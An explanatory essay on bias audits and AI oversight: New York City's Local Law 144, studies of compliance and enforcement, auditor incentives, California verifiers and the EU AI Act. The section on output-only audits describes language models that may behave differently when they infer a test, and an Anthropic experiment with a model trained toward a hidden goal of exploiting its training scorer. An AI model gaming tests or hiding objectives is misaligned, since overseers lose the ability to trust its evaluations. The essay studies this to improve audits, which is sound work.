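New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The law, passed as New York City Council's *Int. No. 1894-A* (2021), bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated tool to screen people for a job or promotion in the city unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. It doesn't apply to the baker's loan application, but it could apply to the bank if the bank used software to rank applicants for a job at a New York branch.

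Whether the law applies depends on how much weight the bank's recruiters give the ranking. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits the law to tools whose output is the only factor, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules a conclusion people reached by other means. If the recruiters give the ranking the same weight as an interview, the bank needs no audit, but another bank using the same software would need one if it gave the ranking slightly more weight than the interview.

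A covered employer has three main duties:

- It must have an independent auditor compare how the tool treats applicants by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.
- It must post a summary on its website with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, and the results.
- It must tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use the tool and which qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses.

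The notice must include instructions for requesting a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation. Using one tool without an audit for a year could cost an employer up to about $547,000. Candidates cannot sue under this law, though they keep their rights under other laws.

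Local Law 144 requires no particular action after a bias audit, however bad the results, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a list of frequently asked questions. The department's rules illustrate a proper audit with a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", on which 75% of Hispanic men but only 25% of Asian women score above the median. The employer in the example could publish these results and keep using the tool, although it might then face a discrimination claim under federal, state or city law.

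### The impact ratio

The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the impact ratio for women is 21 ÷ 30 = 0.70. Federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of possible discrimination. This "four-fifths" guideline is a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

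The ratio does not depend on the number of applicants. If 100 men and 100 women applied, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 30% and 21% about one time in seven. With 1,000 of each, chance would almost never produce such a gap. Employers can leave a group out of the ratios if the group makes up less than 2% of the data, but they must still publish its numbers.

Some tools score candidates without selecting anyone. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, it selects 16% of the men and 4% of the women. The impact ratio for interviews, the decision that matters to applicants, is then 0.25.

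The audits also cover only race, ethnicity and sex. Workday's critics complain mainly of age discrimination, which an audit under Local Law 144 would not measure.

### How pooled data can hide a disparity

An auditor may combine data from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose two employers, X and Y, do this.

| | Women selected | Men selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
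| Employer X | 10 of 100 (10%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 0.50 |
| Employer Y | 80 of 200 (40%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 1.00 |
| Both together | 90 of 300 (30%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 1.00 |

Employer X selects men at twice the rate of women, but the pooled figures show no difference because two-thirds of the women applied to Employer Y, which selects a larger share of applicants of both sexes. Pooling can also create a disparity that no employer caused. If both employers treated men and women alike, but women mostly applied to the one with the lower selection rate, the pooled rate for women would be lower.

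The city's rules allow Employer X to publish the pooled result. An employer may rely on other employers' data if it has given the auditor its own data, or if it has never used the tool before. The employers don't need to be hiring for similar jobs. The summary has to give the source of the data, but the rules don't clearly require it to include Employer X's own rates.

Allowing pooling makes sense because a firm that hires 20 people a year cannot produce meaningful statistics alone. The city could keep pooling and still remove most of the problem by requiring employers with enough applicants to publish their own figures beside the pooled ones.

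### Whether employers comply

In late 2023 and early 2024, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for signs of compliance. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13 (Wright et al., *Null Compliance*, 2024). Each is less than 5% of the employers searched, although surveys suggest that many employers use AI in hiring.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools, or may have emailed the notice to candidates. Others may have decided that their recruiters give the software too little weight for the law to apply, which nobody outside the company can check. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which researchers can count the employers that comply but cannot tell whether the rest are violating the law or exempt from it.

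An employer also has a financial reason to publish nothing. The fine for skipping an audit is limited, while a published ratio of 0.50 could help applicants win a much larger discrimination case. Employers with bad results have the strongest reason to decide that the law doesn't cover them, so the published audits probably make hiring tools look better overall than they are.

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every report they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 44 reports covering 116 audits. Just over half the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.80. This is less serious than it sounds, because one audit can contain dozens of ratios and some of the groups are very small.

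Missing data is a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several audits they far outnumbered those who had. The department does not let auditors estimate the missing information, for instance from names. Suppose a tool selects 50% of men and 40 of the 100 applicants known to be women, for a ratio of 0.80. Another 100 applicants didn't state their sex. If all of them were women and the tool rejected them all, it would have selected 40 of 200 women, and the ratio would be 0.40. If it selected them all, the ratio would be 1.40.

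Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the published ratios and found that, in the worst case, 70% could have been below 0.80. They acknowledge that this case is unlikely. The figure fell to 28% if the missing applicants came from each group in the same proportions as the known ones. Many reassuring ratios are therefore compatible with a substantial disparity, though neither figure shows that a tool discriminates.

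About one in six reports used test data, which the rules allow when there are too few real applicants. In at least one case the auditor generated candidates' scores with a random-number function, so the audit could not measure how the tool treats real people. Some employers advertised their audits as proof of fairness. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the published version omitted the number of applicants in each group.

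The researchers spent most of their time finding the reports and extracting the figures. The city keeps no central collection, employers posted audits in different places and formats, and some replaced last year's audit with a new one at the same address. The researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. They recommend that employers send every audit to the enforcing agency, which would publish them in one place. This would cost little and let a job applicant look up an employer in a minute.

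### What the city found, and what the state found

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints to learn of violations. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (Mayuga, 2025), its commissioner at the time told the City Council that the agency was not expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law when it passed, and had not received many complaints. She described its approach as "education-first".

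The number of complaints was a poor measure of compliance, because applicants seldom know how an employer screened them and the complaints system did not work. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The hotline told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

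The department had also checked 32 companies that had published audits and had found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving matters such as the auditor's independence, the data and how companies posted the results. Because these were only potential violations and one company could account for several, they don't show that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. The companies came from lists of employers known to have published an audit, so they are a poor sample of employers in general. But the comparison is good evidence about the department's checking, because both reviews covered the same companies.

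Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The department fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It agreed to record complaints properly, consult the city's technology office and monitor whether employers repeat their bias audits each year. But it refused to investigate why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, a consultancy that sells bias audits, so they benefit if employers expect stricter enforcement.

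By refusing to look for violations, the department undermines much of what it accepted. A better hotline helps people who know that an employer used an unaudited tool, but applicants are least likely to know this when the employer ignores the law, because it sends them no notice.

Sam Levine, who led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, became the department's commissioner around the start of 2026, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the department more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) says that a new research and analytics division will help the department pursue complex investigations, and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws.

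So far these changes are in the department's capacity and intentions, and it does not appear to have announced a major penalty under Local Law 144 by early December 2026. Much of its new work concerns prices, fees and subscriptions. The city has not amended the law's definition of a covered tool. In May, Council Member Julie Won proposed an AI oversight office inside the department to take complaints about hiring, housing and credit, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026).

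*Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) explains that from October 2027 Connecticut will require employers to tell people about automated hiring tools, including the sources of the data, but will not require the bias audits central to the New York law its legislators borrowed from. Connecticut courts may take an employer's own anti-bias testing into account when someone sues for discrimination. This gives employers a possible benefit from testing that they don't have in New York, but they can keep the results to themselves until a case begins.

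### What an auditor can learn from outputs alone

An auditor who can only submit applications and read the scores can still learn a lot. For example, swapping the names on identical CVs, as Karvonen and Marks did, can reveal bias.

Showing that a system has no faults is much harder than finding one. If a fault affects one application in 10,000, an auditor who tries 1,000 applications at random has about a 90% chance of missing it. A company can also build a system that behaves well only when it detects a test. Volkswagen did this with diesel cars, which recognised emissions tests and reduced their pollution until the tests were over. Some language models may infer that they are being tested and behave this way without anyone programming them to.

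Stephen Casper and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors of advanced systems need more than outputs. They distinguish three kinds of access:

- Black-box access lets auditors choose inputs and see outputs.
- White-box access also lets them examine a model's internal numbers, trace how an input affects them, and retrain the model to see what it could do.
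- Outside-the-box access gives them the training data, code, documentation and results of the company's own tests.

An auditor with white-box access can find failures faster by calculating, rather than guessing, which small change to an input would most affect the output. Outside-the-box access can reveal the cause of a fault, such as a batch of mislabelled records. Developers object that sharing a model's internals could expose trade secrets or let someone steal the model. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could work through a restricted interface or at the company's offices, under contracts that penalise leaks.

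A later experiment supports them. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting known flaws in the software that scores models during training. They then asked four teams to find the goal. Three teams had access to the model's internals and its training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only use the model through an interface like a customer's, and failed. One failure by one team is weak evidence. The successful teams also relied heavily on the training data, so the experiment doesn't show that white-box access alone would have been enough.

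Bias auditors of hiring tools probably need ordinary records more urgently than access to a model's internals. The New York audits mostly fail because they lack records of who applied, which group each applicant belonged to, what score they got, and whether a recruiter then interviewed them. With those records, an auditor could calculate an employer's real impact ratio without access to the model, but the model alone would not be enough. Internals matter more for a large language model, whose behaviour can change with a few words of instruction, or for safety tests, where the dangerous behaviour may be too rare to appear in any sample.

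### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In New York City, the employer or the software vendor chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor cannot work for or have a financial interest in either company, and cannot have helped build or use the tool. But the city does not approve auditors, and an auditor who reports embarrassing results may lose the client. Gerchick and colleagues describe one auditor that passed or failed tools on various standards. They found no published audit in which it failed a tool on any standard, although clients may not have published the failures.

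The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants used to hire and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues changed this for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants, as they describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). The state's regulator assigned auditors to those plants at random, a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. Later, the auditors could also earn more for accuracy.

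Under the old system, auditors reported many plants as just inside the legal limit when they were above it. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The plants also cut their pollution, presumably because they expected honest reports to reach the regulator. Because the researchers introduced the changes together, nobody can separate the effect of the payment from that of the repeat measurements.

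New York could copy most of this by charging every employer that uses a covered tool a fee and assigning auditors itself. Repeat measurements would be harder than returning to a chimney, because rechecking a bias audit requires the same applicants' records, including sensitive data that the employer may have deleted. The Gujarat reform also relied on a pollution limit that the regulator could enforce, but New York could not fine an employer for an impact ratio of 0.50, even if an auditor reported it honestly.

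### Independent verifiers in California

California has looked for an alternative to auditors chosen by companies and inspectors employed by the state. Senate Bill 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, proposed that the state approve private organisations to set AI safety standards and certify models against them. Developers of certified models would have gained some protection in lawsuits over injury or property damage. The law on independent verification organisations that Newsom signed in September 2026 adopted the idea of state-approved verifiers, but the state has not yet certified any.

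Supporters think that private verifiers can hire experts and update their tests faster than a government department could. But developers may choose the least demanding verifier. If one requires three weeks of testing with access to a model's internals and another requires two days of black-box tests, a developer in a hurry will prefer the second. Credit-rating agencies had a similar incentive to lower their standards before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that created mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them.

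Legal protection makes this problem worse, because a developer certified by a lenient verifier would gain an advantage over the people its model had harmed. Offering such protection would be safer if the state first repeated a sample of each verifier's tests and found the results reliable. The state could also assign verifiers, as the regulator did in Gujarat, but developers could then no longer choose one with expertise in their kind of model.

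### Self-assessment in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires a "conformity assessment" before a developer puts a high-risk system on the market. For most of the listed uses, including credit scoring and recruitment, Article 43 lets developers do this assessment themselves, with no outside review required. The supplier of the bank's lending model will check its own quality-management system and technical file against the Act. It will then sign a declaration that the model complies, add the CE mark that appears on toys and electrical goods, and register the model in an EU database.

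Two groups of systems can need an outside assessment. Developers of biometric systems, such as facial recognition, must use a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a member state, unless they have fully applied the relevant harmonised standards. AI in regulated products follows the procedure for the product. For example, a notified body normally examines a system that reads X-rays because European medical device law already requires it.

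The Act's recitals justify self-assessment partly on the grounds that existing certifiers' experience is in product safety. This is a fair reason for a transition period, since an inexperienced certifier could approve a bad system. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to more of the listed uses without a new statute. Until it does, the CE mark on a lending model will mean only that its developer considers it compliant. A bank or applicant who assumes the model was independently tested will trust the mark too much.

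Once a system has been sold, the authorities will have stronger powers than New York's department has. They can demand a high-risk system's documentation and the data its developer used to train and test it. If these are not enough to establish whether the system complies, they can also demand the source code. For banks, the national financial supervisor will normally do this work, and it already has staff who examine lending models. Officials with this access could find kinds of fault that a black-box audit misses, but only if they decide to examine the system.

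### Missing standards

Self-assessment requires precise criteria, and phrases in the Act such as "sufficiently representative" data are too vague to provide them. Harmonised technical standards are supposed to supply the detail. If a developer follows one, its system is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement, and an authority that disagrees has to show why.

In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards by 30 April 2025 on ten subjects, including data quality, human oversight and accuracy. They missed the deadline, which was the main reason for postponing the high-risk duties. In October 2025 the two bodies adopted exceptional measures to finish sooner, such as allowing a draft that passes its first vote to be published without a second.

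Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius objected in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that this arrangement leaves decisions about people's rights to private committees. Deciding how large a gap in error rates a lender may accept is as much a political choice as a technical one. Companies can afford to send experts to years of committee meetings, while few consumer groups can. Skipping a vote saves time but removes one of the later chances to object. Without standards, though, each developer would make the same choices alone and in private, whereas critics can at least challenge a published standard.

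### Enforcement in the EU since August 2026

The high-risk duties do not apply yet, so authorities have not enforced them. In August 2026, authorities mainly gained power over chatbots, synthetic content and general-purpose models. The Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine the developers. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have announced any fines under the Act.

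Four months is too short a period to draw much of a conclusion from. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened formal proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, of €120 million, in December 2025. Part of that fine was for failing to give researchers access to public data. If cases against AI developers take as long, the first fines will come in 2028. National authorities may be slower, since several member states set them up late.
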